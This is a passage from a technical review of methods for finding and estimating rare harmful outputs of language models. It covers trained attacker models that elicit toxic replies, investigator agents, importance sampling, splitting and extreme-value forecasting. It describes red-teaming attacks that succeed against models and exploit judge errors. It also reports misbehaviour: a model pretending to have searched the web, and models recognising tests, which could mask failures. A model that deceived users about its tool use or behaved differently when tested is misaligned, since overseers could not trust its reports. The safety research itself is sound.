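4. Continue from both exchanges in the same way until there have been three turns, which gives seven labelled pairs.
5. Update the attacker on the pairs, then generate new ones with the updated attacker.

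The update uses Identity Preference Optimization, which requires only a label for which of two texts is better. It minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the increase in the attacker's log odds for the preferred text since training began. The fixed target for h is meant to keep the attacker from drifting too far from ordinary language.

Hardy and colleagues compared the result with four other sources of prompts: a model fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations; AdvPrompter, an earlier method that trains an attacker on its own successes; a set of prompts that people had written to provoke chatbots; and the untuned model. Sampling from the untuned model amounts to Monte Carlo sampling. The defender was Llama-3.1 8B.

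| Source of prompts | Unsafe replies | Mean log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Fine-tuned model | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Human-written prompts | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untuned model | 2.6% | 3.07 |

The paper's headline result is a success rate 5.1 times higher, with prompts 2.1 times more likely, but the two figures appear to come from different comparisons. The first is close to the ratio between ASTPrompter and the fine-tuned model (5.3 by the table), whose prompts were slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. The second matches the gap between ASTPrompter and AdvPrompter. It applies per token, so over a 20-token prompt it compounds to a factor of about 3 million. By the same calculation, a 20-token ASTPrompter prompt is about 160,000 times less likely than the untuned model's text, although Hardy and colleagues describe the change in perplexity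 as almost nothing.

Varying γ between 0 and 1 traces a curve of the attacker's success rate against the perplexity of its text. With a lower likelihood weight, the attacker succeeds more often but its text has higher perplexity. A tester can use the curve to choose how much perplexity to accept. However, all the main results come from a single random seed.

Many of these failures may be the defender carrying on what the attacker started, since a model that only continues text will tend to match its tone. The attacker often brought up politics or sex, or swore. The second reward term increases when the attacker itself writes unsafe text, and Llama Guard marked 57 percent of the combined exchanges as unsafe, compared with 39 percent of the replies alone. In tests across four models, the choice of attacker affected the results far more than the choice of defender. Average unsafety scores across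 the four defenders ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 for the attacker trained on Mistral 7B, and from 0.06 to 0.07 for the one trained on the much smaller TinyLlama.

### Sampling prompts instead of finding the best one

An attacker that maximises a reward may end up repeating one prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, saw this with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its objective was the average toxicity of the replies minus λ times the KL divergence from a pretrained language model p. The tilted distribution p(x) · exp(toxicity/λ) maximises this objective and covers many prompts, so at least part of the repetition came from the training algorithm rather than the objective.

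They trained the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead. It learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to

R(x) = T(x)^(1/β) · p(x)^(1/γ),

where T(x) is an average of the toxicity classifier's scores over several replies, and β and γ set how much toxicity and likelihood count. With both set to 1, this is the failure distribution with a gradual score in place of the yes-or-no condition. Training minimises

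( log Z + log q(x) − log R(x) )²,

where q(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x and Z is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every prompt only when q(x) = R(x)/Z. If the attacker writes one prompt too often for its reward, the loss pushes that probability down, however toxic the replies are.

The formula uses a prompt's total probability, which makes it hard to balance likelihood against toxicity. Lee, Kim and colleagues show three prompts with nearly equal toxicity scores whose log-likelihood terms are −83, −88 and −26. An exact sampler would produce the third about 7 × 10²⁴ times as often as the first. The first has 17 words and the third has 10, so length explains part of the gap, and stilted wording explains the rest. Giving toxicity more weight doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker then starts to produce odd text that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic.

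A second stage keeps every prompt that exceeds both a toxicity threshold and a likelihood threshold, then retrains the original model on these prompts, giving each equal weight. The table shows the share of prompts that drew toxic replies from Gemma 2B, the model used in training, and from ten other models.

| Method | Gemma 2B | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
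| GFlowNet | 12% | 4% to 44% |
| GFlowNet, then retraining | 85% | 23% to 77% |

REINFORCE scores best on the model it trained against, but its prompts are nearly identical and exposed a weakness that only one other model shared. The retrained attacker is the most useful for finding different kinds of failure. But the second stage drops the likelihood weighting except for the threshold, so how often the final attacker writes a prompt doesn't indicate how probable that prompt is.

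### Investigator agents and the propensity bound

Toxicity is only one kind of failure. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a model that takes a description of any behaviour and writes a prompt to bring it about. Several of them work at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. When the target behaviour is a particular reply y, the objective is

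average log p(y | x) + β₁ · (entropy of the prompts) + β₂ · (average log p(x)).

The entropy term rewards variety, and the last term rewards fluent prompts. When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best solution is the posterior p(x | y), the distribution of prompts given that the model produced y. This is again the failure distribution, where the failure is that the model produces y.

One experiment used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1. The best solution is then proportional to p(y | x)^(1.67) · p(x)^(0.17), so a prompt that is a million times less probable has its weight reduced only by a factor of 10. With these settings, the language model mainly keeps the prompts readable.

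The researchers collected prompts, recorded the target model's replies, and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply. They then refined it with preference pairs, as in ASTPrompter. Some of the refined investigators ended up just asking the model to repeat the desired text. The researchers therefore repeated the training several times, each time penalising prompts that the earlier investigators would have written, and combined the results. With the best of 25 prompts for each, Llama-3.1 8B supported 85 percent of a set of common misconceptions and displayed 81 percent of a set of disordered behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual. Most of this success came from the first training step, which alone reached 82 and 76 percent.

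Rare behaviours give such training very little to work with. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1 in 10,000 replies to one prompt and 1 in 1,000 replies to another. With 100 replies to each, the chances of seeing none at all are 99 and 90 percent, so the search usually can't tell which prompt is better. Transluce's remedy, the propensity bound, draws replies from a separate proposal model that shows the behaviour more often. A bound of this kind follows from importance sampling:

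log P(failure | x) ≥ average over y from q of [ log U(y) + log m(y | x) − log q(y) ].

Here q is the proposal, m is the model under test and U(y) is the judge's score. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. If q matched the failing replies exactly, one draw would give −9.2 for the first prompt and −6.9 for the second, which clearly distinguishes them. If q is a poor proposal, the bound can be far too low, and two prompts may be ranked in the wrong order.

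According to Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, agents trained with the bound found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. The models tested included Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. But the bound covers only the chance of a bad reply once someone has sent the prompt. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, Schwettmann acknowledges that these techniques don't show how likely the situations are in the real world, and suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulated users.

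*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) is a much larger collection. It catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts, each starting from a single user message. The behaviours range from inventing a name for the user to giving dangerous advice. Some appear in 1 percent of replies and others in nearly all. The catalogue ranks patterns by how surprising or dangerous they are, but it too has no estimate of how many people would send the messages that trigger them.

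### When the judge is wrong

A driving simulator can detect a collision by measuring distances, but a judge has to decide whether a chatbot's reply is a failure, and judges make mistakes. Suppose 1 in 10,000 replies is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful reply but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Then about 99 percent of flagged replies are false alarms, even when the tester draws prompts at random. A search makes this worse because it favors texts that the judge wrongly flags.

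Chowdhury and colleagues first built a self-harm judge that counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful, and their searches exploited errors like this. To fix each judge, they had people label the transcripts the search had found, revised the judge's instructions wherever its verdicts differed from the labels, and repeated the process until the two consistently matched.

Li and colleagues' study of misconceptions had less protection against judging errors, because the model under test was also the judge. One of its published successes is a prompt written like a vampire story whose narrator has been bitten. The model continued the story, which counted as supporting the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires. Hardy and colleagues used Llama Guard both to train the attacker and to measure its success, so their 39 percent success rate includes any Llama Guard errors that the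 attacker learned to exploit.

Weighting by likelihood gives some protection against classifier errors, because a classifier is more likely to be wrong about strange text. The weighting would not have caught the mistake about ice, because that text is ordinary advice in ordinary words.

### What people really send

A language model's p(x) clearly favours text like the model's own, which need not resemble what people type into a chatbot. In Hardy and colleagues' tests, the human-written prompts had a much higher perplexity than the untuned model's own text, a difference that makes the human text about 30 billion times less probable over 20 tokens. This comparison overstates the gap between people and models, because the people were trying to provoke a chatbot and the model's text came from a sampling method that favours probable words.

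Recorded conversations avoid this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated judges count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same judges count them in real traffic to test the forecast made from the simulated replies. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

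The baseline was a set of prompts that OpenAI had selected because they made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measured and whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, and the selected prompts 54 percent. Selected prompts are useful for finding failures, but they are little better than chance at predicting which failures will become more common.

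The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they did better on most of the rates that changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

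Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including how the tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the largest error from using the previous model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For these releases, the simulator was a larger source of error than p(x).

Realistic prompts also matter because language models, unlike aircraft software, can react to being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, and 5.4 percent of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was close to the rate for real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, an unrealistic prompt can hide a failure as well as exaggerate one.

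Hand-picked tests can also be too easy. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) compares an older, hand-curated test set for a spreadsheet assistant with synthetic requests matched to a week of real traffic. The assistant's accuracy score was 4.29 on the older set and 3.71 on the matched one. Oddities in the synthetic requests could explain some of the drop, but the drop suggests that the test writers missed difficulties that users met every week.

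Recorded traffic has three main drawbacks. The first is that only the developer has the recordings, and even OpenAI left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts made with it were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but they were still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

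Recorded conversations also go out of date. Usage changes with the seasons, the news and the product, and old conversations contain no attempts to use a tool that didn't exist yet. They can miss rare failures too. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that favours risky conversations.

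Simulated users could fill some of these gaps if they were realistic enough. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) measures realism by showing a model a synthetic test conversation and a real one for the same task and asking which looks more realistic. A high score wouldn't show how often real users have such conversations. A set of convincing conversations about tax fraud would score well even if hardly any users ask about it.

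### When an adversary picks the prompt

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to cause the failure. Suppose ordinary users trigger a failure once in a billion conversations, but one conversation in 100,000 comes from somebody who has copied a working attack from the internet. The real failure rate is then 10,000 times the estimate for ordinary users. Unlike wind or sensor noise, attackers also respond to repairs, so p(x) changes whenever the developer fixes something.

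The main argument for an unweighted search is that an attacker will use a prompt however improbable it is. If the developer filters out high-perplexity prompts, an attack has to look like ordinary text, so the search needs a likelihood threshold. But the search doesn't need to favor more probable prompts above that threshold, since they aren't more dangerous and an attacker has no reason to prefer them.

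A search restricted to readable text can still be almost as effective. Li and colleagues' investigator wrote readable prompts that succeeded against Llama-3.1 8B on all 50 harmful requests in a standard test, according to a judge that they say produces some false positives. Llama-3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

Recorded traffic also includes attacks on the system. When Li and colleagues trained their investigator first on WildChat, which may contain such attacks, its prompts also worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26 percent of the requests, compared with zero when they used synthetic conversations instead. Recorded traffic can therefore help a tester imitate known attackers, but it doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

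The choice of search should depend on who would be harmed and how. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in distress, the number of victims depends on how many of them write prompts that trigger it, so the tester should weight prompts by how often they occur in real traffic. If a single success could help an attacker cause a catastrophe, the tester needs to know whether any working prompt exists, and that prompt's probability under ordinary use hardly matters.

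## Language model outputs: estimating failures too rare to observe

If a chatbot fails in one answer in a million, a tester who reads 100,000 answers has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. At a billion answers a day, the same chatbot fails about 1,000 times a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone.

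A failure rate of one in a million can arise in two ways. One prompt in a million may make the model fail every time, or every prompt may make it fail once in a million answers. In the first case, the tester has to search over prompts, because repeating an ordinary prompt will never reveal the failure. In the second, the tester can use any prompt but needs a great many answers to it. Usually both kinds of rarity contribute. Below, Q(x) is the probability that prompt x draws a failing answer, so the failure probability is the sum of p(x) · Q(x) over all prompts.

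### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the input by itself. Their models always return the token with the highest logit, the score that a network gives to each possible next token. Each input therefore fails every time or never. A "failure" means that a chosen target token comes out on top:

P = probability, for x drawn from p(x), that the target's logit is higher than every other logit.

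The inputs come from eight artificial distributions over text such as hexadecimal strings and jumbled Python code. Each token is drawn independently, so the probability of an input is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Wu and Hilton picked the target tokens at random, as stand-ins for harmful behaviour.

To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution through each model. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method 65,536 model runs per target. With that many runs, Monte Carlo sampling has a 52 percent chance of returning zero for the most common of these tokens and almost always returns zero for the rarest.

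Two of their methods are importance samplers. Both use exponential tilting, as DiffTilt did, to make inputs that favour the target more common. The simpler one tilts each position in the text separately:

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) · exp( sᵢ(xᵢ)/T ).

Here sᵢ(xᵢ) estimates how much the target's logit would rise, on average, if token xᵢ were at position i. The estimate comes from the gradient of the logit. A smaller T tilts the distribution more strongly. The scores and the proposal depend on each other, so the method refines both over many batches.

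This sampler picks each token independently, so it can't represent dependence between tokens. Suppose each of the last two tokens has 100 equally likely values, and the model outputs the target only when the two match. The sampler can favour one matching pair, but if it favours all 100 equally, it is the same as p(x).

The other sampler tilts whole inputs, with q(x) proportional to p(x) · exp(target's logit/T). Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. It picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that break a chatbot's safeguards. This sampler did better than the simpler one on the larger models but worse on the smaller ones, probably because larger models respond more to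 combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton point out that any search for bad prompts can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights. In principle, this includes the language-model attackers in the previous section, since they assign a probability to every prompt they write. But importance sampling still depends on finding failures. Suppose a model returned the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input with a chosen hash, even though the probability of getting that hash is clearly about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

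### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton's third method estimates the probability without finding a failing input. It uses the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which it computes the logits:

1. Run random inputs through the model and record the activations.
2. Rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal spread.
3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would put the target on top. Split every activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
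4. Pair every a with every b, and count the share of pairs that put the target on top.

The vector in step 3 is what structural engineers call the design point, here in activation space. The gain comes from step 4, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Sorting the a parts makes it possible to count the failures without checking every pair.

Suppose the target wins only if a and b are both unusually large, and each is that large with probability 1 in 1,000. About 66 of the recorded activations have a large a and about 66 have a large b, but the chance that any has both is only 6 percent. Pairing every recorded a with every recorded b gives about 4,300 failing pairs out of 4.3 billion, or about one in a million, which is the correct probability.

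The estimate is correct only if a and b are independent, but step 2 just makes them uncorrelated. If large values of a never occurred together with large values of b, the true probability would be zero, but the estimate would still be one in a million. The method also gains little when failure depends on only one part, such as a, because recombining can't produce a larger a than the largest in the sample.

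Wu and Hilton scored an estimate P̂ of a true probability P by

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so the researchers first passed the estimates through a fitted curve that turned zeros into small positive numbers. Fitting the curve required tokens whose true probabilities were already known, which someone testing a real system wouldn't have. Both importance samplers had lower penalties than the recombination method. A fourth method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

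### Zeros and overestimates

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the fitted curve. The importance samplers often found no input that produced the target, particularly for the rarest tokens, and returned zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. They attribute the overestimates to activations that are uncorrelated but not independent. They also fixed a bug in the recombination method's published code, which improved the method's results.

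Their own method applies multilevel splitting to activations rather than text, because activations can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The robustness of an activation is the highest competing logit minus the target's logit. The method starts with 2,000 activations, keeps the 40 percent closest to failure at each level, copies them, and gives each copy 900 small random moves. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

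The moves must preserve a density, so Parulekar and Liu fit one to recorded activations. They modeled each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. The method therefore estimates the probability of failure under this fitted distribution rather than the original p(x). Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

To score estimates of zero, Parulekar and Liu define a new cost:

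P^(α−2) · ∫ (t − P) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from P to P̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how large the loss is for underestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has about the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the loss is almost the same as Wu and Hilton's. The table gives the average loss for models with one, two and four layers.

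| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| Recombined activations | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

The importance samplers were the best methods in 2024 but are now the worst. Estimates of zero account for much of this, since at α = 2 a single zero for a one-in-a-million token incurs a penalty of about 3 million. The ranking of the other two methods, splitting and recombination, depends on α. Splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes gives estimates that are far too low, while recombination tends to overestimate, which protects it from the largest penalties. An estimate that errs on the high side may suit a developer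 deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release better than a team that has to investigate every alarm.

Splitting's worst results came from the hexadecimal strings, and they depended on the tail of the fitted distribution. In a test with 12 targets, the default Student-t distribution gave one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low, while a normal distribution gave 11 such estimates. As with the simulated drivers, ordinary samples provide little information about the tail, which determines the estimate. Repeating the run doesn't reveal the problem, because five repeats for the same token agreed closely even when all were wrong.

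The reference probabilities are also imprecise for the rarest tokens. For a one-in-a-billion token, 4.3 billion inputs produce about four failures, so the reference value has a relative standard error of about 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu dropped tokens with fewer than 20 recorded failures, splitting no longer consistently beat the recombination method at α = 1.5. Splitting kept its advantage when they gave more weight to the rarest remaining tokens.

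Splitting is slow too, taking about seven minutes per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for the recombination method. The paper's operation counts suggest that splitting for 256 tokens takes roughly a quarter to a half as much computation as the brute-force run, which measures every token at once. The saving would be far larger for a single event.

The models in both studies have at most four layers and 512 numbers per activation, which makes them far smaller than any current chatbot. The inputs aren't sentences that anyone would type, and the failure is always a single token. Parulekar and Liu give safety testing of deployed models as a motivation for their work, but they don't claim that their experiments demonstrate it.

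### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use larger models and full prompts. They estimate Q(x) for a small sample of prompts and use the pattern in those estimates to predict Q(x) for the riskiest prompt in a much larger sample.

The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape for the score −log(−log Q). If Q(n) is the risk that only one prompt in n exceeds, this gives

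−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

with constants C and k that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the risk has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking in magnitude by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in n. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then fail about once in 460 answers, the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60, and the riskiest of a million about once in 15.

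For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

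The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 percent figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

Measuring Q(x) properly takes many answers per prompt, so most of the tests instead used the probability that the model gives one particular sentence of instructions, which can be computed in a single pass. This measure missed the same instructions in different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they had excluded substances for which some request in the first 100 already succeeded more than half the time.

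They also forecast the total risk, the chance of at least one failure when every prompt gets one answer:

1 − ∏ (1 − Q(xᵢ)).

The probability of at least one failure can be high even if no prompt is especially likely to cause one. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, it is 63 percent. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The extrapolation can't account for a kind of prompt missing from the sample. If one prompt in 50,000 always causes a failure for some unrelated reason, a sample of 1,000 has a 98 percent chance of containing none, and the fitted line won't show it. A deployment of 100,000 prompts has an 86 percent chance of containing at least one. In the experiments, the small and large samples came from the same generator, so the tests didn't cover users who change their behaviour. The forecasts also reached at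 most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, while a real deployment would require several more.

### Rare answers to one prompt

Ordinary safety tests often take a single answer to each prompt, so they can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safeguards. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, first when the model always chose its most probable next token and then across 10,000 random samples.

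| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, that is a rise from 5 requests to about 232. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

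Angell and colleagues use importance sampling over answers to estimate Q(x) with fewer samples. Their proposal distribution is an altered, less safe copy of the model, tuned with the cross-entropy method.

The copy has to stay close to the original, because the weight of an answer is a product of one probability ratio per token. If the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective sample size for 200-token answers falls about 7-fold. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it falls about 3,000-fold.

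The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues say that 500 samples are enough to estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000, while the same number of Monte Carlo samples would have a 95 percent chance of containing no failures. They also tested two models on 20 leading questions each for flattery and made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as Monte Carlo sampling in every test, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault. A tester needs the model's weights to make the altered copy, so outsiders can't apply the method to a closed model.

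The reference estimate for each harmful request came from brute force, using 10,000 ordinary answers. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size contains one harmful answer on average and none 37 percent of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answers, and this skews the comparison. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, brute force has about a 10 percent chance of finding a harmful answer. When it does, its estimate is at least ten times too high, so even a perfect importance sampler would seem to underestimate the risk. Some published estimates are far too small to check this way. One for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, so brute force would need about 200 billion answers, on average, to find one failure.

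### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing their meaning. The rewording often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. With Phi-4, one question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated risk of about one in a million, while its most dangerous rewording had a risk of 19 percent.

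Direct sampling confirmed that such differences are real, although picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates them. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 tries at each wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the originals and 61 percent of the worst rewordings.

If people used the original xenophobia question and its 25 rewordings equally often, and only the worst one were dangerous, the average risk would be about 0.7 percent, nearly all of it from that one wording. An accurate Q(x) for the original question would not reveal that risk, so a tester needs estimates for many wordings, weighted by how often people use them.

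Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to predict the risk of new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 2 percent of tested prompts exceed a given level, then 100 new prompts have an 87 percent chance of including at least one that does. The predictions worked well on the reworded requests, but this test was easier than predicting failures on new requests. Each request had 25 rewordings, and the test randomly assigned 30 percent of all rewordings to the tested set and the rest to the new set. Nearly every request appeared in both sets, so the new prompts were mostly rewordings of requests already tested.

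### Splitting answers as the model writes them

Weighted ensemble sampling needs no altered copy. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced it in 1996 for simulating how proteins bind, and Liu and colleagues applied it to language models in October 2026. The original model writes every word, and the method only decides which unfinished answers deserve more continuations:

1. Start N answers, each with weight 1/N.
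2. Let the model extend every answer by a few tokens.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into groups.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing answers from that group at random, with chances proportional to their weights.
5. Divide the group's total weight equally among its new members.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete. The estimate of Q(x) is the total weight of the failing ones.

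Suppose 1 percent of answers to a harmful request begin by complying, and 1 percent of those are harmful, so that Q(x) is 1 in 10,000. Of 1,000 answers, about 990 begin with a refusal and 10 by complying, which gives the two groups total weights of 0.99 and 0.01. After regrouping, each group has 500 members, so each compliant answer has a weight of 0.01 / 500, or 0.00002. About five of the 500 compliant answers are harmful, which gives an estimate of 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000, with an error of about 56 percent. With plain sampling, 1,000 answers would usually contain no failures, and matching this precision would take about 30 times as many answers.

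The estimate is correct on average for any grouping. Suppose an unfinished answer has weight w, and its group has total weight W and n places. Each place goes to this answer with probability w/W, so it receives nw/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the expected total weight of the copies is w, the answer's original weight.

The grouping does affect the scatter. A good grouping puts together answers with similar chances of failing. The judge's score helps little when an answer has only a few words, so Liu and colleagues first group answers by the model's internal activations and switch to the judge's score later. If the groups are random, the method duplicates some answers and drops others for no benefit.

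### What the gains amount to

Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The failure was a toxic continuation of a given opening, which has a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. Each method produced about 40 estimates, using 14,336 samples for each. The last column shows how many plain samples would match the precision of one sample from each method. The values for the two rival methods are calculated from the published spreads.

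| Method | Standard deviation of one estimate | Plain samples per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, activations then judge's score | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score only | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, an earlier method, learns to steer unfinished answers toward failure. On this measure, plain sampling would have been more precise than either rival. The best grouping roughly halved the number of samples needed, and another grouping by activations did not reduce it. Even with the best grouping, a single estimate was typically off by about 160 percent. The best grouping had a clearer advantage in how rarely it returned zero, which happened in only 3 percent of runs and would have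 happened in 84 percent with plain sampling.

The paper's headline errors are much smaller, at 4 percent for the best grouping and 10.5 percent for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, because they describe the average of all the runs. These small differences mean little because the reference probability has an error of 28 percent, as only about 13 of the roughly one million plain samples used to estimate it were toxic.

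Failures were more common in the tests of Llama-3.1-8B with harmful requests. For a disinformation request with a risk of 2.6 percent, weighted ensemble estimates from 1,024 samples had a spread of about 20 percent, about the same as plain sampling. For a request about illegal goods with a risk of 0.25 percent, their spread was less than half that of plain sampling. The gain also appeared only for the rarer events in the highway tests, but Liu and colleagues repeated each estimate only five times.

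Weighted ensemble sampling has a further advantage when the definition of failure changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures between six and seven times as common. When they rescored the stored samples, the estimates from the best groupings stayed within about 2 percent of the reference. Those from the two rival methods were about 60 percent too low, because a proposal aimed at the old failures seldom produces the new ones. Testers often change the definition by revising their judges, as Chowdhury and colleagues did after the mistake about ice.

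### The judge's errors

Wu and Hilton didn't need a judge, because they could check directly which token had the highest probability. When the failure is a harmful answer, the estimate also counts harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags.

A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 could produce figures like those for Llama-3.1-8B. With 10,000 samples per request, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of requests even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues' judge seems to be better than that, since it flagged answers to only 17.9 percent of the requests put to Olmo-3-7B. If it made mistakes equally often on both models, false alarms could explain at most about 18 points of Llama's 74 percent, though they could explain more if Llama's harmless answers look more suspicious to the judge.

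Some cases are also matters of opinion. When a user called the nine-to-five working day outdated, Llama-3.1-8B replied that many people share this view and that the schedule's limitations have become increasingly apparent. The judge gave the reply the highest possible score for flattery.

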